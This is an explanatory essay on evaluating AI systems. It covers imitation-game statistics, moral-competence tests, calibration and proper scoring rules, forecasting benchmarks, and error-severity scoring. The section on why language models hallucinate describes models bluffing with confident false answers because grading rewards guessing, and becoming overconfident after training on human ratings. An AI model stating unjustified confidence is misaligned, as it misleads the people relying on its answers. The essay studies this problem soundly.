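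The team suggests that short time limits may explain why other studies found that machines passed. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The team's judges spent a median of 12 minutes on the machine game, less than the 15 minutes that Jones and Bergen allowed when GPT-5 and Llama passed. Longer games did not produce detectably better verdicts in the team's own data, but there was only one wrong verdict in the machine games, so the analysis had little chance of detecting a difference.

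The difference between the models seems a better explanation. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and its prompt told it to write formally, in answers of at most two sentences, while making frequent grammatical errors. Few students chat that way. The nearest match in the other study, GPT-4o without a persona, lost 79% of its games within five minutes. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may extend to other models because progress has become incremental, but that is hard to reconcile with the GPT-5 games. Someone could settle the question by testing GPT-5 with its persona and no time limit.

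### When a pass means that nobody found a difference

Jones and Bergen note that most experiments look for a difference, but a machine passes a Turing test when the researcher fails to find one. That can happen for many reasons, such as bored judges clicking at random. The study included ELIZA to check for this. The judges identified it as a machine in 77% of the short games, so they were not just guessing.

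An imitation test can also fail because it has too few games, and including ELIZA doesn't prevent this. Online workers picked GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt as the human in 32 of 76 games (42%). That isn't significantly below half, so by the usual rule the model passed. The students picked it in only 18 of 65. Across both groups, the judges were right in 91 of 141 games, or about 65%, so people could probably often spot the model even though it passed with the online workers.

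The problem is much worse in small studies. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) proposed a harder version of Turing's game, the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to pass for a particular person with judges who know that person. They built an impersonator of the lead author from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. For each reply, the system searched ten years of his private messages (about 434,000, including those sent by other people) and gave the model relevant passages, along with a personality test and a 2,400-word autobiography. The game set a topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, to stop judges from asking what he gave them for their birthday.

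In ten rounds, the system competed against one of the author's friends, who was also pretending to be him, and the judge picked the system in seven. In twenty rounds, it competed against the author himself, and the judge picked the author in thirteen. Neither result differs significantly from chance. The researchers do not claim that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that his friends cannot tell it from him. They note that a study this small could detect only large effects, and they offer the results as a hypothesis.

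The number of rounds a test needs can be calculated. With 20 rounds and the conventional 5% threshold, the judges have to be right at least 15 times before the result counts as better than guessing (14 or more happens by luck nearly 6% of the time). Suppose the judges can tell the author from the machine well enough to be right in 65% of rounds over the long run. Their chance of scoring 15 or more out of 20 is then only 25%, so three in four such studies would find no significant difference despite a real one. Reducing the misses to one study in five would take about 90 rounds per study.

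The 13 correct answers out of 20 are mild evidence that the friends could tell the difference. That result is about two and a half times as likely if judges are right 65% of the time as if they are guessing, though this slightly overstates the evidence because 65% is the rate the study observed. The friends' comments also suggest they could tell. Several found the style overdone, with too many emojis and the same greeting repeated, and one noticed that the author's habit of pushing back when provoked was missing.

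Equivalence testing, a statistical remedy, reverses the burden of proof. Before the study, the researcher states the largest difference that would be too small to matter. For a Turing test, this might be 10 percentage points either side of the 50% expected by chance, so judges would have to be right between 40% and 60% of the time. The researcher then assumes that the true rate lies outside that range, and may claim equivalence only if the data rule this out on both sides. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the judges' accuracy must fall entirely between 40% and 60%.

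A small study cannot pass this test by accident. Even if the judges in a 20-round study scored exactly 10 out of 20, the score expected from guessing, the interval would run from about a third to two-thirds, which is too wide to show equivalence. The researcher needs roughly 215 rounds to have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence when judges are guessing.

A claim that a machine passes needs only an upper limit on how often judges correctly identify the person, since nobody would fail a machine for being picked too often. With a limit of 60%, Llama with its persona passes in Jones and Bergen's 15-minute run, because judges identified the real person in 67 of 151 games and the data rule out a true rate above about 51%. GPT-4.5 with the bare prompt and online judges does not pass, because there were too few games to rule out a rate as high as 67%. The choice of 60% is arbitrary, and a bank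 worried about fraud might want a different figure from a company selling digital companions, but the limit has to be written down before the results come in.

### Passing for an expert

The Personal Imitation Game used judges who knew the target well, which makes the test much harder. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a separate study, also based on one person's message archive, in which imitations did far better with strangers than with acquaintances. Machine imitations of experts benefit in the same way, because most people who read them don't know the field.

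Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and the model, kept four of the model's answers to each, and asked people to find the real answer among the five. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work were right about half the time, although the researchers had expected 80%. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts. Ordinary participants, who were asked only to spot the human philosopher's answer, did little better than chance.

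The model fooled the public and often fooled experts, but it didn't pass, because the experts were right more than twice as often as they would have been by guessing. Even a pass wouldn't have shown that the answers were good philosophy, because the experts were choosing the answer that sounded most like Dennett, and a weak argument in his style would have worked as well as a strong one.

Gudibande and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested whether models that sounded expert were also right. Developers at the time were training small open models on ChatGPT's answers, a cheap way to get something that seemed nearly as good. The team built several such copies, and paid raters judged about 70% of their answers equal to ChatGPT's or better. The team then tested the copies on factual knowledge, coding and general ability. On tasks that the training answers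 didn't cover, the copies had closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. Training on more of ChatGPT's answers didn't help much, but starting from a more capable base model did. The copies had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and the raters, who seldom checked the facts, rated them highly for it.

The models in both studies are now out of date, and later work has overturned one lesson that people drew from the second study, that copying a stronger model cannot transfer ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 outputs from its reasoning model R1, most of them worked solutions filtered for correct answers. One of these smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems from a hard American mathematics contest. The same base model solved 47% when DeepSeek trained it by trial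 and error instead. Copying long, correct working evidently teaches a model more than copying finished answers.

The lesson about measurement has held up better. Problems with known answers were needed to show that the 2023 copies had gained almost nothing and that DeepSeek's had gained a great deal. The raters in 2023 could not see the lack of improvement, and raters of the same kind would not have been able to see DeepSeek's gains either.

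### Agreeing with people's moral verdicts

Unlike mathematics problems, most moral questions have no known answers, so researchers have often used people's opinions as the answer key. They give a model a short scenario, ask whether the act was wrong, and score the model by how often it agrees with the majority. This tests imitation rather than accuracy, because a model gets full marks for predicting what people would say. To get the top score, it has to repeat the majority's mistakes. In a society that accepted slavery, for example, it would have to accept slavery too.

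Related studies ask people whose moral reasoning they prefer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults read evaluations of wrongdoing without knowing that some came from an AI, and rated the AI's higher on almost every quality, including trustworthiness. When they then had to say which evaluations came from a computer, they did better than chance, so the AI failed as an imitation. The researchers suspect that people recognized its answers because they were too good. The philosopher Joshua May, in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), mentions findings that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning even to that of the Ethicist, the *New York Times* advice column.

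Preferences of this sort depend on more than the reasoning. *A moral Turing test* found that people correctly guessed the source of a justification less than 75% of the time, but agreed less with any justification they believed came from an AI, whether or not they were right. Typos, length and words such as "lives" and "save" also affected their guesses and their agreement. Messick would call all of these effects construct-irrelevant variance. The bias against AI would tend to lower a model's ratings and a polished style would tend to raise them, but nobody knows how closely the two effects cancel out.

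Haas and colleagues (2026), in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature*, object to the whole approach. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Their "facsimile problem" is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Its training data includes the standard dilemmas and centuries of commentary, so it can produce a good essay on a runaway trolley by imitating them. The distinction matters more when a hospital wants help allocating organs than when someone asks about trolleys, because a model that responds to the right considerations is more likely to cope with a case that nobody has written about.

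They propose looking for cases in which a facsimile and the real thing would give different answers. In one example, a man cannot have children and his father offers to donate sperm. The baby would genetically be the half-sibling of the man who raises it. This sounds like incest, but most of what makes incest wrong is absent, since nobody has sex with a relative and all the adults consent. A model that works by association would probably treat the donation as incest. A model that weighs the considerations might still raise concerns, but different ones, such as the child's interests. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta*, a Spanish press account of the proposal, describes the case as one that seldom appears in training data. But models may already have been trained on similar cases, since fertility doctors have published ethical guidance on donation within families. Later models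 could also be trained on the example itself, now that *Nature* has published it.

A second proposal is harder to spoil. The tester changes one detail of a scenario at a time, sometimes a detail that matters morally and sometimes one that doesn't. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, and a competent model should change that verdict if the lie protects her surprise party, but not if the only change is that it's Tuesday. The same method exposes what Haas and colleagues call brittleness: researchers have found models giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a short reply. Testers can generate endless variations, as they do by altering known questions in other subjects, but somebody still has to decide which details matter. People in different cultures will decide differently, and the roadmap leaves this problem to a worldwide effort.

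*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that the usual moral scenarios leave out part of the skill of moral judgment, namely noticing what is morally important. A typical test vignette is a few sentences long, and nearly every sentence bears on the verdict, so its writer has already picked out what matters. The study compared six leading models with non-experts and professional philosophers, scoring them on whether they identified the relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a coherent judgment and saw what further information they needed. The models generally beat the non-experts on ready-made vignettes, but several did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant detail.

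In Messick's terms, the tidy vignettes underrepresent the construct because they state facts that a practitioner would have to notice. A nurse, for example, has to notice during a busy shift that a patient who keeps agreeing to everything has not understood the consent form. The reversal concerns particular models from 2025, and newer ones may be better at picking out what matters from a long text, but the vignettes would still underrepresent the construct.

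*Beyond Verdicts*, by three of the same researchers (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), proposes that evaluators assess the quality of the reasoning instead of scoring verdicts. This would be an improvement, but if the graders respond to fluency, as the raters of the ChatGPT copies did, a good imitation of reasoning will still get good marks. Varying the details is safer because it checks whether the verdict depends on the reasons the model gives.

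May told UAB Reporter that he doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, though future ones might. His own argument implies that no existing test can show whether a system has it.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The facsimile problem has an older and more extreme form. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour, with a good reply at each point. Their machine finds the conversation so far in the list and types the next line. It would do as well in Turing's game as the programmers, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether something is intelligent. His machine is a version of the enormous table that posed a problem for Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition of understanding.

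A rough calculation shows how enormous the table would have to be. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, the median conversation had eight messages, so about four came from the judge. Suppose each was ten words long, and the judge had ten sensible choices for each word. The table needs a reply for every possible sequence of 40 words from the judge, or 10 to the power of 40 entries. (The machine's own lines don't add to the count, since the judge's words determine them.) With one carbon atom for each entry, the table would weigh about 200 billion tonnes. In the 15-minute games the judge sent about 11 messages, and the same assumptions give 10 to the power of 110 entries. The observable universe has only about 10 to the power of 80 atoms. Allowing five choices per word instead of ten gives about 10 to the power of 77 entries, which is still far too many to build.

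So nobody could build a machine that works this way. The usual reply to Block is that a real machine that passes a long enough test must be doing something cleverer than looking up answers, because it has to reply well in far more conversations than it could store. Block could accept this, because he was attacking the idea that intelligence consists in responding well, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But people who use Turing's game as evidence about real machines don't need that definition, so they can reasonably answer Block by pointing to the size of the table.

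This argument shows less than it seems to, because the calculation assumes a judge who might type anything, while most real judges made small talk. Someone could write good replies to "how was your weekend?" and a few hundred similar openings, and these would cover a fair part of a five-minute chat. ELIZA won 23% of its games with a short script. Language models are very different from such a list or script, and they plainly compose replies to sentences that are new to them. But showing that a system is not a table of all conversations doesn't show which of its abilities go beyond recall. To test that, judges have to ask questions that can't be answered from recall, and few judges in these games did.

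### Whether current systems meet Turing's standard

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in a February 2026 comment in *Nature* that current AI systems are already generally intelligent by reasonable standards, including Turing's. The narrow factual claim that AI meets Turing's standard has good support. Given a persona, at least three models have done about as well as real people in imitation games of the usual form, two of them in games lasting 15 minutes.

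Temtsin and colleagues would dispute even this. They hold that no one before them had followed Turing's instructions closely, and that claims of a pass are premature. They are just as critical of those who want to abandon the test. Others are already looking for successors, judging by the title of a 2026 article in *Science*, "The next Turing tests".

A more serious difficulty is that Turing meant the game to cover much more than judges asked about in the recent games. Jones and Bergen quote his view that the machine would have to imitate people in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavor". He imagined judges asking for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. The recent judges were free to ask for all three, but in seven out of eight games they didn't ask about knowledge or reasoning at all. A claim of general intelligence concerns the range of things a system can do, and these games sampled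 very little of it. The *Nature* comment also invokes other standards, so its conclusion may still be right, but most of the support has to come from tests of what the systems can do.

Organisers could get closer to Turing's intention by paying judges for correct verdicts and choosing judges who would ask about many subjects. The models might then fail more often, in some games because they had answered too well. For example, a judge who asks for the product of two six-digit numbers and gets it in a second knows which witness is the machine.

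## Tests of calibrated judgment

Readers can't tell from a confident sentence alone whether the confidence is justified. Suppose two medical chatbots both write "this is very probably viral". One is right nine times in ten when it uses the phrase, and the other uses it for every sore throat. Even expert judges couldn't tell the two systems apart by reading that sentence. Someone has to collect a few hundred such statements, find out what the patients actually had, and count how often each chatbot was right.

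Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. A single answer tells us little about it, because a well-calibrated system that states 80% confidence should still be wrong one time in five. Even 100 answers give only a rough estimate, since a perfectly calibrated system that states 80% confidence every time would get between 72 and 88 right in about 95% of such tests.

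### Scores that reward an honest probability

The tester also needs a scoring formula under which a system cannot improve its score by misstating its confidence. The obvious formula, the distance between the stated probability and what happened, fails this requirement. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%. If she says so, she loses 0.3 points when it rains and 0.7 when it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.42. If she says 100%, she loses nothing when it rains and 1 point when it doesn't, for an expected loss of 0.30, so she can expect a better score by exaggerating.

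Squaring the distance fixes this. The result is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, and lower is better. Saying 70% now costs the forecaster 0.21 on average, and saying 100% still costs 0.30. In general, if the true probability is q and she states p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She cannot affect the first term on the right. The second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so she does best by stating the probability she believes. A formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

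The logarithmic score is also proper. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so her expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). This is lowest when q/p = (1 − q)/(1 − p), which again means p = q.

The two rules differ most in how they penalize false certainty. The Brier score gives a wrong answer at 99% confidence a penalty of 0.98, and one at 99.99% barely more, because the maximum is 1. The logarithmic score gives the same two errors penalties of 4.6 and 9.2, and its penalty for a wrong answer at 100% confidence is infinite. The logarithmic score suits a tester who regards false certainty as disastrous, and the Brier score suits one who doesn't want a single error to decide the whole result.

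### Three systems that each get 80 right

Suppose three systems answer the same 100 questions, and each gets 80 right. An accuracy table would show a three-way tie.

| Stated confidence | Calibration penalty | Credit for separating | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 99% on every question | 0.036 | 0 | 0.196 | 0.929 |
| 95% on 60 questions (57 right), 57.5% on 40 (23 right) | 0 | 0.034 | 0.126 | 0.392 |

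The system that always reports 80% confidence receives a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 for each of its 80 right answers and 0.8² = 0.64 for each of its 20 wrong ones. The penalties total 16 points, or 0.160 per question.

The middle columns split the Brier score into parts. All three systems start from 0.160, the share of answers they got right (80%) times the share they got wrong (20%). The tester groups each system's answers by stated confidence. The calibration penalty is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the share right in each group, averaged over all the answers. For the system that always states 99% confidence, that is 0.19², or 0.036. The credit is the squared gap between each group's share right and the overall 80%, averaged in the same way. It is larger when a system's stated confidence better separates the answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't.

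The system that always says 80% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help its user decide which answers to check. If she has time to check 40 of the 100, she has to pick them at random and will find about 8 of the 20 errors. With the system that varies its confidence, she can check the 40 doubtful answers and find 17 errors.

### Letting the system decline to answer

Many users would prefer a system that answers when it can do so correctly and otherwise responds "I don't know". Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition of understanding always permits that response. An exam can reward using it sensibly by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold the tester picks. If a system has probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is above zero only when p is greater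 than t.

A threshold of 50% therefore means a penalty of 1 point, 75% means 3 points, and 90% means 9. Here are the totals for the three systems, if each answers only when its stated confidence is above the threshold:

| Cost of a wrong answer | Always says 80% | Always says 99% | Varies its confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary right-or-wrong grading) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
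| 3 | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| 9 | 0 | −100 | 30 |

A penalty of 3 points shows the advantage of identifying doubtful answers, but it doesn't expose the overconfident system, because both fixed-confidence systems still answer every question. At 9 points, the system that reports 80% confidence declines every question, while the one that reports 99% still answers them all and loses heavily. A tester should therefore use several penalties.

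Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and declining earns t, so that a system does best by answering only when its confidence is above t. Averaged over every threshold t from 0 to 1, its score is (1 + share right − Brier score)/2. This combined score closes a loophole in the Brier score. A system that chooses its own answers could get a perfect Brier score of 0 by answering every question wrong and stating 0% confidence each time. Its combined score would be 0.5, the same as that of a system that always declines.

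### Whether grading teaches models to bluff

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary grading is one reason language models hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. In their opening example, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

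Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. A model can't infer a stranger's birthday from a pattern, so if it has hardly seen the date, it can only spread its probability over the calendar. That is the right amount of uncertainty, but if the model then gives a date, it will nearly always be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this. Any model that generates text can also be used to classify statements, by counting a statement as true when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's rate of false output is at least about twice that classifier's error rate. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

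"Why Language Models Hallucinate" limits its proof to models that fit their training text well, and denies that falsehoods are inevitable. A model could learn in later training to say "I don't know", but the paper argues that models mostly don't because of how people grade them. Of the ten influential benchmarks it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but might still score it below an answer rated fair despite factual errors. If two models know the same things, one that always guesses when unsure will score higher than one that says it doesn't know, and developers choose methods and models partly by such scores.

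The revised version that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini had the higher accuracy, though it was wrong nearly four times as often. When the prompt told both models never to decline, GPT-5-mini guessed at almost everything and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy had been lower because it declined so many questions, so this is another case in which a model's performance understated its competence.

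The argument shows that grading rewards bluffing, but not how much of the bluffing this causes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that grading rewards guessing but lists other sources of overconfidence, including training on human ratings that reward confident answers whether or not they are right. Such training would produce bluffing even if no benchmark existed. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but this fits either explanation. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini although it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions, which lowered its accuracy. A strong version of the argument does not easily explain that decision.

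Their remedy is also open to objection. They want existing benchmarks to state the penalty in the prompt, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does. But people who use chatbots rarely say how sure they want an answer to be, as the *Nature* version concedes, and a model that respects a stated threshold might still bluff when the user doesn't state one. A scheme that sorts every response into right, wrong or declined also has no category for a useful hedge such as "some time in autumn", and it treats all wrong answers as equally bad, a problem that harm-weighted scoring tries to correct.

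### What models do when wrong answers cost points

India's JEE, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, takes marks off for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Anthropic has reported a similar "net score" for AI that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence.

The *Nature* experiment tried several penalties on four leading models in February 2026. Their developers have since replaced all four models. The experiment also tried a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice, compares its answers, and declines to answer if they disagree.

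| Model | Share right, no scoring rule stated | The same, with the consistency check | Average score when told of a 1-point penalty | The same, with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The consistency check looks like a mistake under ordinary grading because it reduced every model's number of right answers, but it helped every model under a stated penalty for wrong answers. This directly supports the claim about incentives, since the same improvement looks good or bad depending on the scoring. Scoring also changes the models' ranking. With no rule stated, Claude Opus 4.5 had the fewest right answers but declined about a third of the questions, and it moved from last place to second when the researchers took off a point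 for each wrong answer. They warn against reading much into comparisons between models, which ran on default settings.

When told of a larger penalty, 3 or 9 points, the models declined to answer more often. Without the consistency check, however, all four still scored below zero, lower than if they had answered "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. So the models could adjust to the penalty, but they overestimated how often they were right.

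Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of fields, measures overconfidence by comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports calibration errors above 70% for most models on the benchmark. The figure seems to date from mid-2025, when every model got fewer than 30% of the questions right.

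A lower calibration error for a newer model would be hard to interpret. Suppose a model always gives its confidence as 95%. If it gets 20% of the exam right, its confidence is 75 points too high. If a later version gets 60% right and still gives 95%, the gap falls to 35 points, although its confidence is no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who reports calibration error should also report how well the model's confidence makes that distinction.

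### Doctors and new information

Good judgment also involves changing one's mind by the right amount. A script concordance test, which medical schools use, describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, adds a piece of information, and asks how far it should change the doctor's opinion. Suppose a woman is suddenly short of breath and the doctor suspects a blood clot in her lung. A good candidate will say that a clot is more likely if she has just got off a 14-hour flight, but that being left-handed makes no difference.

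McCoy and colleagues built a benchmark of 750 such questions from ten international datasets and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025 (PcMED Project, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*). The models often did worse than senior residents, who are doctors near the end of their specialist training. AusDoc's *AI can't beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* attributes this to overconfidence. McCoy told the outlet ICT&health that advanced models often overrate trivial details and fail to revise their conclusions when the facts about a patient change. Some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful had made them more overconfident, which fits the explanation based on human ratings.

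An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, found that o1-preview, a model built to reason at length, did worse on its test than the older GPT-4o, although it did better on other medical benchmarks. The test therefore seems to measure something that ordinary medical exams don't. Both models are now well out of date, so the result may not hold for current ones.

A more basic reservation is that script concordance tests conventionally give marks for agreeing with a panel of experienced doctors, with partial credit for answers that only some of the panel chose. The score doesn't depend on whether the woman actually had a clot. "Overconfident" here means that a model revised its estimates more than the doctors did. If doctors tend to react too little to new information, a model that reacted correctly would lose marks. The panel's opinion is probably a good guide in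 most cases, but the test is closer to a test of imitation than its subject suggests.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasting tests don't have this problem, because later events determine the answers. They also avoid contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, since nobody knows the answers yet. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *ForecastBench*, a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, and compared models with the public and with expert forecasters on 200 of them. According to the research group Epoch AI, some questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates others from databases.

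The experts are superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. They outperform ordinary forecasters partly because they are better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which they did this as reliably for events 300 days away as ordinary forecasters did for events 60 days away.

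AI has quickly caught up with human forecasters. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of the models and might stay ahead until mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang had built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

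Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim of parity. The company has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its main objection is sound. The human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, and the institute has to estimate statistically how those people would have done on later questions. The company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term. Also, the institute found that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. As with the Turing test, failing to find a difference is weaker evidence of parity than showing that any difference is small.

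The Metaculus Cup compared people and machines directly, but the people who enter are not necessarily the best forecasters. It also gave the most points to those whose forecasts were the most accurate for the longest time, so a program that can follow the news all day has an advantage unrelated to judgment. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches but still concludes that AI is now close to human performance.

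A contestant can also win a forecasting contest without having the best expected score. Suppose everyone thinks an event is 60% likely. A contestant who says 100% will beat those who say 60% with probability 0.6, although her expected Brier score is much worse (0.40 against 0.24). Over many questions the luck in such gambles tends to cancel out, but with hundreds of entrants the winner has probably been lucky as well as skilled, so three AIs in the top five are better evidence of skill than one AI in first place.

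### Copying the crowd

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current market price, which is already a good probability estimate. A program that repeated this price would be about as well calibrated as the market without having any forecasting ability of its own. Dominus (2026), in a forum post, checked how many forecasters improve on the price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to judge, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for running many tests at once. The two that came closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters.

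A good score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of forecasting ability. The best forecasters may still be doing more than copying, because a small advantage is hard to detect. Suppose the market probability is 70% and a forecaster correctly gives 75%. Her expected gain on the Brier score is 0.05², or 0.0025 per question, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck on each score. She would need about 2,350 independent questions like this for an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant advantage, and far more after a correction for 527 tests.

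Questions without a published price are a better test. ForecastBench's database questions have none, but Good Judgment objects that AI has structural advantages on them, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025) doubts the relevance of some, such as those about chess players' ratings. Betting real money is another check, because a bettor who agrees with every price has no reason to bet. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, co-founder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But one big winner among many bettors is weak evidence. A public record of all the AI-assisted bets would be more informative.

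### Calibration on other questions

Calibration depends on both the system and the questions, so it can change even when the system does not. A system that always gives 99% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on an exam easy enough for it to get 99 out of 100 questions right, while one that always gives 80% would be 40 points overconfident on an exam where it got only 40% right.

A model that is well calibrated in one setting may be poorly calibrated in another. *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities* (2025), a preprint, reports a test in which two models checked items against CONSORT, a checklist for reports of clinical trials. Both models overestimated their accuracy by a factor of at least ten. The overestimate varied with the prompt and was especially large when the prompt asked the model to play a role. Training on specialist material improved performance but not calibration,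 so a hospital could not assume that a medical model was better calibrated than a general one.

Forecasting ability may not carry over fully to the questions institutions need answered. A government choosing a policy wants conditional forecasts, such as how a ban would change the crime rate. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that the AIs of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and it is now preparing a new test. The Metaculus Cup has a four-month horizon, while many institutions plan years ahead. A forecaster at Mantic, an AI forecasting company, told Hindustan Times that he thinks people still forecast better than AIs over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

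## Tests of how bad the errors are

A perfectly calibrated system that is 99% sure of every answer will get about one in a hundred wrong. Neither calibration nor accuracy measures how much harm that wrong answer could do. On a medical exam, a model loses the same mark for naming the wrong discoverer of penicillin as for prescribing penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it.

Expected loss takes the difference into account. The tester sorts errors into types, estimates how often the system makes each type (f), and multiplies by what such an error costs (c):

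expected loss per answer = f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + … + fₖcₖ

Accuracy is the special case in which every error has a weight of 1, so the sum is the error rate. Penalties that encourage a model to abstain are usually also the same for every error.

An average also implies that a large enough number of typos is as bad as a death. Anyone who rejects that can set a separate limit on the most serious errors, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham do with their cap on ridiculous answers.

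### Chess moves scored in two ways

Chess is well suited to measuring how bad errors are because a strong chess program, or engine, can estimate how much each move lowers a player's chance of winning. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, count a move as a blunder if it lowers that chance by at least 10 percentage points. A tester can also score the same moves by agreement, which is how often a program picks the move that a person played.

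The team built Maia, a program meant to choose the same moves as human players. It has the same basic design as Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, but Maia learned from human games, 12 million for each band of skill. The team tested it on games between players rated 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525. They left out the first few moves, which players often memorise, and moves made in a rush.

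At their best, the Maia models predicted 52.9% of the human moves. Leela predicted 46.0% and Stockfish, a traditional engine, 41.1%, although both play far better than the people in those games. When the team let Maia search through possible continuations, as strong engines do, its accuracy fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. Even for weak players, the strongest version of Stockfish predicted moves better than weakened versions did.

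Maia was also the best at predicting people's blunders, and each one it predicted raised its agreement score.

Agreement with an expert seems safer, but it can also hide large losses. In this invented example, two players each make 100 moves in positions where the expert's move is the best one, and the costs are in percentage points of winning chance:

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that match the expert's (no cost) | 90 | 60 |
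| Small slips (1 point each) | 8 | 40 |
| Blunders (40 points each) | 2 | 0 |
| Total lost | 88 | 40 |

Player A matches the expert 1.5 times as often as Player B but loses more than twice as many points. If each blunder lost fewer than 16 points, A would be the better player by both measures.

This kind of test also depends on the tester seeing the blunders. A tester who looked at only 20 of A's moves, chosen at random, would miss both blunders nearly two-thirds of the time. In that case, A would appear to lose about 0.08 points per move, against 0.40 for B.

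The same choice arises when developers train a model. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes two ways to learn from Stockfish. A model can learn to copy the engine's chosen move, which treats every other move as equally wrong, or it can learn to predict the value of each possible move, which distinguishes small mistakes from serious ones.

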